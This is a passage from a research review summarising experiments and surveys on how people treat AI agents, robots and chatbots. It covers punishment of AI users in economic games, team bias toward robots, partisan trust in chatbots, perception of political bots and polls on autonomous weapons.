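On average they paid about 7 pence to destroy 36% of the earnings of workers who had used the AI for every grid. They destroyed more from workers who had used the AI more. Some people in games like this destroy money for no apparent reason, so not all of the 36% is punishment for using AI.

Some of the workers had to report their own AI use. Deciders punished workers who reported using no AI more than those whom the experimenters had observed using none, presumably because they doubted the reports. But they punished heavy users who admitted their use less than heavy users whom the experimenters had observed. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, by contrast, people who said nothing about their AI were not penalized, perhaps because silence doesn't raise the suspicion that a denial does.

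This is limited evidence about agents because Gemini was only an adviser. It supplied answers, and the worker chose whether to use them. Niszczota and Grützner explain the punishment by the idea that rewards should match effort, so a worker who copied the answers from a friend might have fared just as badly. The experiment didn't test this. In terms of the four cells, it covers someone else with an AI and someone else alone, but no human helper on either side.

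In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in which one of the two players could ask a chatbot for advice and both players knew which one could. The 484 participants cooperated at much the same rates with and without this imbalance. First movers in the trust game trusted an assisted partner 56% of the time and an unassisted one 46%. Fear of the other side's AI would produce the opposite pattern, but with about 50 pairs in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

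Players' views of the game and of each other differed depending on who had the AI. In the trust game, where the receiver can take everything, players rated the game as less fair when the receiver had the AI (53 out of 100) than when the sender had it (67) or nobody did (64). In the prisoner's dilemma, players without the AI gave higher competitiveness ratings than players with it. Receivers also expected cooperation less often from a sender with an AI (53%) than from one without (82%), but only about 20 people in each group answered. Shen and colleagues have people with and without AI on both sides, so in principle they could calculate how much of the gap is specific to AI. They would need far larger groups, and the result would apply to AI advice, since the players still made every move themselves.

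### When both sides have agents

Most people in these experiments were in interactions where only one side had an AI. That will become less typical as agents spread. Anthropic's staff markets gave everyone an agent, but had no human negotiators for comparison. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gave everyone access to an AI and let them decide at each turn whether to use it.

The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both parties, but players kept their values private. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Gemini model. An "advisor" proposed a move that the player could change or ignore, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" made the move without asking. Only the delegate is an AI agent as this report uses the term.

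When players were asked which AI they would want in future, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. One player liked the advisor because "I still have full control". People's reluctance to let an AI act, which the meta-analyses found across many settings, evidently extends to an AI that works for them. But in the delegate games, when it was their turn to propose a trade, players still let the delegate do it almost half of the time.

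The delegate may have been the better choice. Groups with access to it captured more of the possible gains from trade than earlier groups without AI, while groups with the advisor or the coach did about the same as those earlier groups. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues attribute this advantage to players' habit of overruling the AI. Players changed nearly a third of the offers they requested from the advisor before sending them, more often to make the trades smaller than larger. Time pressure may also have contributed, because players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took about ten of them.

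Other people's delegates did no visible harm. Players who never let the delegate propose a trade did at least as well as those who did, and better than players in the earlier groups without AI, though this could be due to chance or to which players chose to go without. As with ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma, the other party's agent may have been good for them. But Zhu and colleagues hid who was using AI, so players could not treat a rival's delegate differently. The experiment compares people's own moves with their own AI's moves and does not test how they would react to someone else's AI.

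### Giving a bot permission to deceive

A rival's agent behaves only as well as the rival wants it to. In *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, Young (2020) describes a series of studies by Jonathan Mell and colleagues at the University of Southern California. They asked 741 people which tactics they would approve of when negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car. Some people imagined negotiating in person, and others imagined programming a bot to do it.

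People approved more of deceptive tactics, such as showing anger on purpose to get concessions or pretending to lose interest, when they imagined programming a bot to negotiate for them than when they imagined negotiating in person. This measures what people would let their own representative do, not how much they trust it. Nobody gave instructions to a real bot, and people might have accepted deception just as readily from a human agent they had hired. Still, this is one reason to be warier of an opponent's bot than of the opponent in person.

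Experience can make this worse. In the last study, 190 people negotiated online against a bot for ten minutes, then said how they would behave next time. Young reports that those who had faced a tough, competitive bot became more willing to deceive, although the bot had not deceived them, while those who had faced a fair one became less willing. The bot's manner, nice or nasty, made no difference.

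## Is being put on the same team enough to make people favour a machine?

Sharing a team label with a machine may be enough to make people favour it, but the evidence is limited and some of it suggests otherwise. People favour a machine on their team more reliably when they also share in its results and face a common opponent, and both give them reasons to favour it that have little to do with loyalty.

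In the games with ChatGPT, the other side's agent could always cost a player money. To measure the effect of loyalty alone, researchers need groups whose members have no practical reason to favour each other. Social psychologists have known how to create such groups since about 1970.

### The minimal group design

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues looked for discrimination that neither self-interest nor old hostility could explain. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe in *Minimal Group Effect*, the researchers asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each teenager privately which group they were in, supposedly based on these answers, though the groups were actually assigned at random. None of the teenagers knew which group anyone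 else was in.

The teenagers then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups, with nothing for themselves, by choosing from a list of paired amounts. The pairs help to separate people's motives. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*, gives the example of someone who could award 12 points to their own group and 11 to the other, but prefers 11 and 9, giving up a point for their own group to widen its lead. Fairness strongly influenced the choices in these early studies, but people still favoured their own group, and sometimes cared more about its lead than about its total.

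The finding has held up well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found own-group favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though more in some than in others. But Otten reviews two objections that matter for the experiments with machines. First, people may favour their own group because they expect its members to return the favour, in which case self-interest would still play a part. Second, the bias is much less dependable when people hand out punishments instead of rewards, although Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues call that evidence mixed.

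### A machine in the group

Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal group*, tried the design with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They told some of their 45 participants that the robot belonged to their own group, and the rest that it belonged to another. People who shared a group with NAO rated it more positively, saw it as more human-like and were more willing to interact with robots in general.

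With 22 or 23 people on each side of the comparison, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. The study also didn't test a human in NAO's place, so the result can't show whether people favour a robot in their group as much as they would a person.

An older experiment suggests that a team label does very little. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, had 56 students rank twelve items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, discuss the items with a computer that had ranked them differently, and then rank them again. Half of the students were told that they and the "blue computer" were the blue team. The others were "blue individuals" working with a green computer. Separately, half were told that they would receive the same evaluation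 as the computer, and half that the researchers would judge only the student's own work.

The blue team label had no detectable effect on any of the seven measures, but the shared evaluation affected all of them. Students who expected to be judged together with the computer felt more like a team, moved their rankings closer to its own, and found its information better and friendlier, although it gave everyone the same information. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only when it leads people to feel they depend on each other. Another possible reason is that their blue team had no rival, whereas Tajfel's teenagers always had another group to compare with their own.

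Adding a rival team didn't make people favour the computer on their own team in Johnson and Gardner's *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (2005). Sixty students worked alone, in one of two human teams, or in one of two teams that included the computers. Overall, the teams made no difference. Among the 28 students with the most computer experience, those with a computer on their team rated its information lower than the others did and followed it less. That is the reverse of favouritism, but it rests on about nine people per condition.

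The largest and most recent test comes from Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. They showed 500 Americans clouds of dots and asked whether each cloud had more or fewer dots than a given number. Each person then awarded points, supposedly worth money, to one other "agent" that had done the same task. Half read that this agent was a human, and half that it was an AI. Without learning how the agent had answered, people chose among pairs of awards. In each pair, one award would apply if the agent had given the same answer as they had, and the other if it had given a different one.

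People gave more points to an agent that agreed with them, whether it was a human or an AI. Zhuang and colleagues scored this favouritism on a scale from −12 to 12, where 0 means none. For the AI, the averages on their three measures were 3.5, 3.0 and 1.3. The scores for humans and AI differed by only 0.05 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.61. The researchers had predicted that people would treat the AI more harshly. How much people said they trusted AI had no detectable connection with how they awarded points.

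This experiment fills all four cells, and the part of the gap that is specific to AI is about zero. But the situation was strange, because an AI has no obvious use for money and Zhuang and colleagues deliberately left vague what it would do with it. People may have applied the same rule to whatever recipient they were given. The experiment also had no groups. An earlier experiment with humans had found that a single disagreement about dots or paintings produces the same bias without anyone being assigned to a team. Perhaps people in these studies reward agreement, and a group label works partly because they take it as a sign of agreement.

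### Sparing the robot, blasting the human

The best-known robot experiments also make the teams compete. In *Teammates first*, Fraune, Sabanovic and Smith (2017) set teams of two humans and two robots against each other and let the players punish one another with noise. People treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team. In *Ties That Bind*, Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in Japan and again found that people favoured their own team's humans and robots.

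In the 2020 experiment with 81 students, whose ratings of the four kinds of player appeared earlier, teams competed to guess the price of an item. Each team's guess was the average of its members' guesses, and the closer team won the round. One member of the winning team then set a noise level for each of the eight players. The levels ran from 80 to 135 decibels, and players saw a chart showing that pain begins at 120, though the real blasts never went above 100. Fraune had rigged the game so that every student won half of the rounds and set the noise four times.

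Students gave robot teammates softer noise blasts than human opponents. A player's team affected the volume far more than whether the player was a human or a robot. Team membership scored 0.59 on a measure of how much of the relevant variation in volume each factor explains, while being human scored 0.18. Students liked robot teammates and human opponents about equally, but felt more like part of a group with the robots (4.49 against 3.73 on a seven-point scale).

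The students' willingness to hurt a human to protect a robot is less alarming than it sounds. They had heard that the robots disliked the noise as much as humans did, and when asked afterwards, they didn't rate the robots' pain as reliably lower. They also had to give somebody the loudest blast, because they could use each volume only once per round, whereas Tajfel's teenagers could choose something close to an equal split.

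The contest also gave players reasons to look after their team. A robot's guess counted towards the team's result, and a spared teammate might return the favour. Teammates' blasts, which a computer generated, were also about 15% softer than opponents' blasts. The softer blasts can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier study players favoured their team before they had heard any. Still, if a mere label has little reliable effect on punishment, as Otten concludes, the competition probably explains much of the strong effect here.

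Fraune's main question was whether robots need to look human to benefit from being on a person's team. Some students had NAO robots that greeted them in English. Others had iRobot Creates, Roomba-like wheeled discs that only beeped. Students treated the talking robots more like humans, both in their ratings and in the noise they chose, and being humanlike seems to help a robot on either team. But the advantage of being a teammate was about the same for both kinds. Teammates were rated higher than opponents by 0.32 points for the NAO robots and 0.34 points for the discs.

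### When one's own robot does badly

People sometimes judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, looked for it in a game where students tracked one of three cups being shuffled on a screen. Two identical NAO robots gave their own answers, and the student could then keep or change their choice. "Psyc Bot" supposedly ran on an algorithm by psychologists at the students' own university, and "Eng Bot" on one by engineers in Cape Town. A hidden experimenter actually controlled both robots.

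The first experiment, which tested whether students favoured Psyc Bot, had only 18 participants. Fifteen of them picked Psyc Bot when told to choose a robot for another task. They also sat closer to it (136 centimetres away, compared with 150 for Eng Bot) and rated it very slightly more intelligent. These last two differences are statistically significant only because Steain and colleagues tested for a difference in one direction. The students were no more likely to switch to Psyc Bot's answer than to Eng Bot's. The groups were also not really minimal, since a psychology student might sensibly expect people who study human vision to be good at tracking cups.

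In the second experiment, with 72 students, one robot was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Steain and colleagues report that students rated an unreliable Psyc Bot as less intelligent, trustworthy and warm than an unreliable Eng Bot. However, students followed Eng Bot's advice less when it was unreliable, while unreliability made no significant difference to how often they followed Psyc Bot's. So they may have judged their own robot more harshly in the questionnaire but been more forgiving of it in the game.

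Even the harsher ratings are uncertain. In every condition, one robot was reliable and the other was not, so students with an unreliable Psyc Bot always had a reliable Eng Bot next to it. Those students sat 151 centimetres from Psyc Bot and 134 from Eng Bot, perhaps only because they preferred the better robot. Across all conditions, students sat about 10 centimetres closer to Eng Bot, the opposite of what the first 18 had done. The students also never found out which answers were right, though they could notice that the unreliable robot disagreed with them more often. These results are therefore poor evidence about how people react when their own agent makes a mistake they can see.

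### From robots to AI agents

None of these machines had a principal, and in Fraune's game the students never even saw what an individual robot had guessed. An AI agent that negotiates for its user resembles the computer with the shared evaluation more than the one with the blue label, because its user gains or loses by what it does. People probably will favour such an agent, but they would have reason to do so without any group loyalty. The harder case is an agent that shares only a nationality or an employer with the person judging it. There the evidence about labels alone is what counts, and it comes down to one small positive study, two that found no overall benefit, and a large one about agreement. (Political loyalty, which is anything but minimal, may work differently.)

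Experiments that pit teams of people and language-model agents against each other seem to be very rare. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that most of what researchers know about cooperation with AI comes from one person dealing with one machine. One group experiment, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), varied whether a teammate was labelled human or AI. How much people cooperated depended on how the group behaved, and the label made no detectable difference. But participants thought of the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, and the experiment compared humans with AI only within the participant's own team.

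Several other recent studies apply Tajfel's ideas to language models, testing whether the models favour their own group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) looks for a bias against humans, and *Truth or Tribe* (2026) for a bias towards models with similar personas. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when it had no group identity and 16.7% when it belonged to their own group. These results might matter to someone choosing an agent, but the studies don't measure how people feel towards one.

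*A moral Turing test* argues that people can also treat "human" as the ingroup and "AI" as the outgroup, which would make someone's own AI agent an outsider on their team. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) has some evidence for this from two American samples of about a thousand people each. Participants imagined joining a work team at a new job, and they identified with the team less if it included a robot. In Fraune's contest, team membership clearly mattered more than whether a player was human or machine, but those students were competing against opponents, while the people imagining a new job were not.

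## Do people trust an AI more when it shares their politics?

People trust a chatbot more when they think it shares their politics, and they resist its arguments more when told it favours the other party. But many people see AI as neutral, and while they do, they may listen to it more openly than they would to a human opponent.

Political parties differ from the teams in the robot experiments because supporters usually chose their party, often years ago, and disagree with the other side about things that matter. This makes it easier to find that people trust their own side's AI more, but harder to explain why. A conservative who trusts a conservative chatbot may be favouring a fellow conservative, or may expect conservative answers to be right more often. Most of the systems in this research also give advice, news or arguments and don't act for anyone, so the results are better evidence about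 group membership than about agents that act for people on opposing sides.

### Chatbots with political views

The broadest evidence comes from *When AI is (not) in your camp*, a set of five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. In three of them, both conservatives and liberals put more trust in chatbots that shared their politics, apparently because they saw those chatbots as similar to themselves. But someone who trusts a chatbot for other reasons may assume that it agrees with them, so in the other two studies the researchers varied the similarity themselves. Making the chatbot more similar to the participant raised both trust and willingness to use it.

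In one task in the last study, participants made a real donation decision after a chatbot's recommendation. The recommendation seems to have influenced people who did not already know the charity, which makes sense because people who know a charity can judge it for themselves. But this was an exploratory result in one subgroup, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

People may also react to the politics of an AI's developer. In *Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?*, Chen reports a survey and an online experiment in which people were less likely to access and use an AI system when they thought its developer's politics differed from their own. Neither their beliefs about the system's accuracy nor differences in how well their trust matched its performance explained this. Chen concludes that the cause is ingroup bias.

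This argument by elimination leaves at least one other explanation open. Someone can think a product works well and still refuse to do business with its maker. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) mentions a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, a reaction to political donations by AI companies and their executives. People who cancel a subscription for that reason are trying to keep their money from their opponents, which has more to do with conflicting interests than with loyalty for its own sake.

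All of these results compare one AI with another, so the gap may be no wider for chatbots than for newspaper columnists.

### Warning people about ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how people respond when they hear that an AI leans towards their political opponents. In December 2025 and early January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT over three rounds. Each held a view that mainstream academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

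Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- The first group saw a blank screen.
- The second read that AI systems may be biased, with no mention of a direction.
- The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about mainstream media and progressive websites, Democrats about cable news and conservative websites.
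- The fourth read the same warning plus some true facts about Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him speaking at the White House with Trump. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House.

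In the first group, agreement with the original view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 with the warning about training data, and by 0.86 when the warning also covered Altman's politics. This last warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% interval: 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%.

The general notice about bias made no detectable difference. People seem to ignore a warning that an AI is biased unless they are told it is biased against them.

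DiGiuseppe and Robison also analysed the transcripts to see how people resisted. Participants who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than unwarned participants, which the researchers take as a sign that people were defending their party. But if party loyalty were the main cause, the warning should have worked best on strong partisans and on people who particularly dislike the other party, and the researchers found no clear difference in either case. The results fit at least as well with ordinary caution, since someone who hears that a source is slanted has a reason to examine its arguments more closely.

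Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment measured how much persuasive power an AI loses by seeming hostile, but not whether it would gain any by seeming friendly. It also didn't include a human economist with the same alleged bias, so the 28% loss could be about the same for a person.

People can trust an AI less and still be influenced by it. Even with the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants chatted with politically biased models in one task about their political opinions and another about allocating a budget. Even people with opposing politics moved towards the model's position. Recognising the bias did not protect them, although knowing more about AI helped slightly.

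That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the warning experiment, because the two situations differ. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose at random who would get a warning, and gave it before the conversation. People who notice a bias on their own may differ from others in other ways, and they can notice it only after they have seen some of the model's argument.

### Do parties pay a price for deceiving people with AI?

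If people are lenient toward their own side's AI, they might also be lenient toward their own party when it misuses AI. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, expected this double standard. They first asked 1,199 Americans about 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. Of those who gave an answer, 68% saw a norm violation in using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) to attack an opponent. But 53% also saw a violation in using AI for transcription, so people seem to dislike AI in politics fairly generally.

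To test the double standard, the researchers recruited 4,451 people, split about equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Partisans who read about their own party's candidates saw more of a norm violation than partisans who had read nothing, but they did not rate their party any lower.

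Jungherr and colleagues correctly conclude that partisans disapprove in principle but won't punish their own party in practice. But opponents and independents did not punish the party either, and further tests ruled out any substantial change in its ratings in all three groups. The results therefore don't show a double standard, which would require people to treat the two parties differently. Opinions of the two main American parties are probably so settled that a short text about AI can't shift them. Opponents may also have disliked the party too much already for their ratings to fall much further.

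Opinions about AI itself were easier to move. Of the Democrats who had read nothing, 28% wanted an immediate stop to the development and use of powerful AI. Support for a stop was higher among Democrats who read about either party using AI to deceive voters. At least on this question, they held even their own party's deception against the technology. However, nobody read about a party deceiving voters without AI, so some of the reaction could be to dishonest campaigning in general.

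A campaign can lose trust by using AI when people's opinions of it are less fixed. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered very important. In the scenario, either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot tried either to inform or to persuade them.

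In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Open persuasion provoked a similar reaction. This experiment is closer to a test of AI agents than most of the others, because the chatbot talks to voters on a campaign's behalf. But the researchers varied only the purpose of the contact and who made it, so the experiment can't show whether people would react less negatively to a campaign they support.

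### AI as the neutral party

Most unwarned participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. An AI with no known politics may have an advantage over a human opponent, whom people expect to be biased and out to win.

In *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek tested this idea in four experiments with 2,061 people. Each participant read arguments against their own position on a policy issue. Someone in favour of vaccines, for example, read a case against vaccination. The researchers changed only whether they attributed the arguments to an AI or to people.

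Participants were more receptive when they thought an AI had written the arguments. They considered the AI less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* also reports that people in the third experiment were more willing to share the AI's arguments and look for more information about them, and that people in the fourth felt less animosity towards the other side.

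This is the opposite of what happened in the games with ChatGPT, where people treated their partner worse when an AI was deciding for them. The partner in those games was an anonymous stranger, whereas here the human alternative to the AI was someone arguing for the other side. Lu and her colleagues used only unwelcome arguments. They would need to test welcome ones too to find out whether attributing arguments to an AI narrows the gap between the two sides or makes all arguments more acceptable.

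People who are willing to listen may not change their minds, although Lu's team found some preliminary signs that they do. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, messages written by AI moved people's views on policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labeled as AI-written moved people about one point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone believed the labels. The messages did not necessarily oppose the reader's views, so this result doesn't refute Lu's, but it suggests that seeming neutral generally adds little persuasive power.

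Research on false beliefs suggests the same. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no sign that an AI became less persuasive when the researchers called it an expert, which implied that it was human. Its proposed explanation is that the facts and evidence persuade people, and that it matters little whether they see the source as impartial.

People may also turn to a neutral machine to keep power from the other party. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed about 2,500 Americans in 2024 on whether AI should set the country's base interest rate, which is normally the Federal Reserve's job. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell anyone that a president from their own party, or from the other one, had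 appointed Powell.

People who read that the other party's president had appointed Powell were more likely to support handing the decision to AI. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that support rose by over 45% among people whose belief about Powell's party changed because of the message. The average effect on everyone who read it would be smaller. The AI was the same for all groups, so how attractive an AI seems can depend on which human it would replace.

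This advantage seems to vanish with news. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of made-up social media posts with news headlines. For each pair, people chose the headline they trusted more and the one they would rather read. The posts were attributed to Fox News (Republican-leaning), MSNBC (Democratic-leaning), CBS News (used as the neutral source) or "AI News", an outlet that supposedly worked without human intervention. The researchers also varied whether a post named a human author, an AI author or no author.

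People strongly preferred news from their own side and rated AI-attributed news as low as news from the other side, contrary to the prediction that it would rank between the two. This held for both divisive and less divisive topics, regardless of people's general attitudes to AI.

One possible reason is that "AI News" did not exist, so people were comparing an unfamiliar outlet with three famous ones. A new outlet with human reporters might have done badly too. Readers may also judge news differently from arguments, because they can weigh an argument for themselves but usually have to take a reporter's word for what happened.

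This experiment could also directly test whether party loyalty is stronger towards humans or machines. Zoizner and colleagues varied the outlet and the author separately, so the friendly and hostile outlets each had some posts with a human author and some with an AI author. Comparing these four combinations would show whether an AI author reduces trust in an outlet more among its opponents than among its own audience.

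### Taking opponents for bots

In the studies so far, people believed they were dealing with an AI. On social media they often have to guess, and their guesses depend on their politics. In *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) asked 491 Americans to rate whether a human or a bot (an account run by software) had written each of eight tweets, from 1 for "definitely a human" to 7 for "definitely a bot".

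| Average rating | Liberal tweets | Conservative tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.17 | 4.39 |
| Republicans | 3.69 | 3.82 |

Each party rated its opponents' tweets as more bot-like than the opponents did. The gap was 0.57 points for conservative tweets and 0.52 for liberal ones. In a second study, half of the tweets came from a Russian operation to disrupt American politics and half from ordinary users. People could tell the two apart to some extent, but they showed about the same partisan bias toward both.

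People also think that bots mostly work for their opponents. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, 452 Twitter users rated how much people create bots to support each party's goals. According to the paper's online appendix, Democrats gave an average rating of 4.06 for Republican goals and 3.02 for Democratic ones. Republicans gave 4.06 for Democratic goals and 3.26 for Republican ones.

Democrats may be partly right that bots mainly help Republicans. Independents also gave a higher rating for Republican goals than for Democratic ones (3.89 against 3.54), and Schweitzer and colleagues cite evidence that political bots have mostly targeted conservative networks and causes. But the two parties can't both be right that bots mainly help the other one.

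Democrats and Republicans also make different mistakes when telling bots from humans. In a second experiment in the same paper, with 619 people, Democrats' odds of mistaking a bot for a human were about three times as high when the bot supported Democrats as when it supported Republicans. For Republicans, the bot's politics made almost no difference. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which reports an online experiment with 656 people, found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

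In most research on trust in AI, people learn that a machine is involved, and that changes how much they trust it. Here, people first disagree with a message and then conclude that a machine wrote it. Someone answering a survey about "the other side's AI" may therefore be thinking of a lot of human-written material.

People may overestimate how common bots are. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan, Yang and colleagues found that participants estimated on average that 32% of social media accounts were bots, whereas a scholarly estimate for Twitter in 2017 was 9% to 15%. Participants also thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves (3.1 against 2.0 on a five-point scale).

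Wischnewski's dissertation on Twitter users suggests that seeming to be a bot hurts an account more with people on its own side than with people on the other. Users mostly ignored accounts they disagreed with, whether a human or a bot seemed to run them, so seeming to be a bot could hardly reduce engagement further. Among accounts they agreed with, users were less likely to engage with those that behaved like bots.

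### When does an AI look neutral?

In their last study, Schweitzer and colleagues showed 500 people a tweet praising a politician from the other party, and told half of them that a bot had posted it. Trust in the tweet averaged 1.72 out of 7 when it was attributed to a bot and 3.02 when it was attributed to a human. The difference was more than 0.9 standard deviations, several times the average aversion to machines in the meta-analyses. Yet Lu's participants were more open to messages they disagreed with when the messages came from a machine.

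These results conflict only if people see a bot and an AI as the same thing. Schweitzer's participants had just read about "tweetstorms", in which bots post many identical messages at the same time, and had seen an example. Somebody evidently runs such a bot to promote the politician. Lu's participants were receptive partly because they thought the AI had little wish to persuade them. An AI probably loses this advantage if people think it is working for their opponents.

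The warning experiment supports this explanation. ChatGPT became less persuasive once people read that it leaned towards the other party, even though DiGiuseppe and Robison left the model and its instructions unchanged. Still, a tweet praising a politician and a reasoned argument about policy also differ in ways other than who seems to be behind them. To isolate that factor, researchers could use the same argument in all four cells and add a human and an AI that work for neither party.

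Whether people see an AI as neutral also depends on their own views. In the first of two experiments in *Artificial Ideologies*, 483 people talked to an AI assistant that either shared their views on politics, race or gender or was presented as neutral. They rated the assistant that agreed with them as more objective than the neutral one, and people who saw an assistant as more objective were more willing to let it make decisions. Some of people's trust in "neutral" AI may therefore be trust in an AI that agrees with them. If so, asking people whether they want a neutral assistant won't show whether they would all accept the same one.

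Politicians can also change how neutral an AI looks. In a nationally representative American survey experiment, Calice, Bao and colleagues (2023, *Polarized platforms?*) found that partisan cues shape people's beliefs about bias in the algorithms that select news on social media. Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned participants, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among those who had read the warnings, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant, because suspicion had risen in both. Since a few sentences had this effect, two surveys a year apart could find quite different own-side gaps for the same chatbot.

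## Do people accept military AI for their own country because rivals may have it?

To some extent they do. In two polls, Americans were about 15 percentage points more willing to have AI weapons developed when the question mentioned that other countries were developing them. But news that allies are developing such weapons also raises support, so fear of rivals can't be the only reason. Hardly anyone has asked people about the same weapon in enemy hands, so there is little direct evidence that people are more accepting of a weapon when their own side has it.

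Of all AI agents, autonomous weapons should be the most likely to produce a wide gap between how people see their own side's agents and the other side's. They select and attack targets without a human approving each one. They usually act for a state, so the opposing sides don't share a country as rival political parties do, and people on the other side may be killed.

### Opposition to autonomous weapons in general

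Early polls asked about lethal autonomous weapons without saying whose they were. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries how they felt about the use of these weapons in war, and 61% were opposed, 22% were not and 17% were unsure. The campaign against "killer robots" commissioned the poll, and Human Rights Watch, which coordinates the campaign, published the results. Ipsos had found 56% opposed in 23 countries in January 2017 and, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), found 62% opposed in 28 countries in 2020.

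Two thirds of the opponents in 2018 said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. Opposition ranged from 78% in Turkey to 37% in India, with China (60%), Russia (59%) and the United States (52%) in between. In China it had risen by 24 points in less than two years. Ipsos had slightly changed the question, but a jump of that size suggests many people had no settled opinion.

If a poll doesn't specify whose autonomous weapons it means, an American who opposes them may be thinking of American drones, Russian drones or weapons in a film. The answers give a baseline for how people feel about the technology, but they can't show whether people make an exception for their own army.

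### Can a survey measure the public conscience?

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans a plain question about autonomous weapons and found that most, including most military personnel, were opposed. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know whether people would still be opposed if they had a reason to want the weapons. In a 2015 online experiment, he asked some Americans a question much like Carpenter's, and 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure.

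Other participants first read about a situation in which the weapons either protected American troops or served an offensive purpose, and were or were not more effective than the alternatives. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), support was 61% when the weapons protected troops and worked better, and 41% when they were offensive and worked no better. The second figure is close to the 38% who supported the weapons without reading about a situation, so the description made little difference unless the weapons had a clear benefit.

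Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the "public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899 and covers weapons and methods that no specific rule mentions. Human Rights Watch had used the clause to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Carpenter argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had led his respondents by asking them to assume benefits that might not exist, and had never asked them to assume that the weapons would malfunction or kill civilians. She also argued that he had measured the wrong thing, because a conscience is supposed to restrain people from doing what is useful. People who give way when the benefits are large enough may still object morally. Some people will approve of torture in a survey if they have to assume that a bomb is about to go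 off and that torture works, but that doesn't make torture acceptable to the public conscience.

She added that half the respondents were still opposed after reading about the benefits. That can't be true of the most favourable version, in which 61% were in support.

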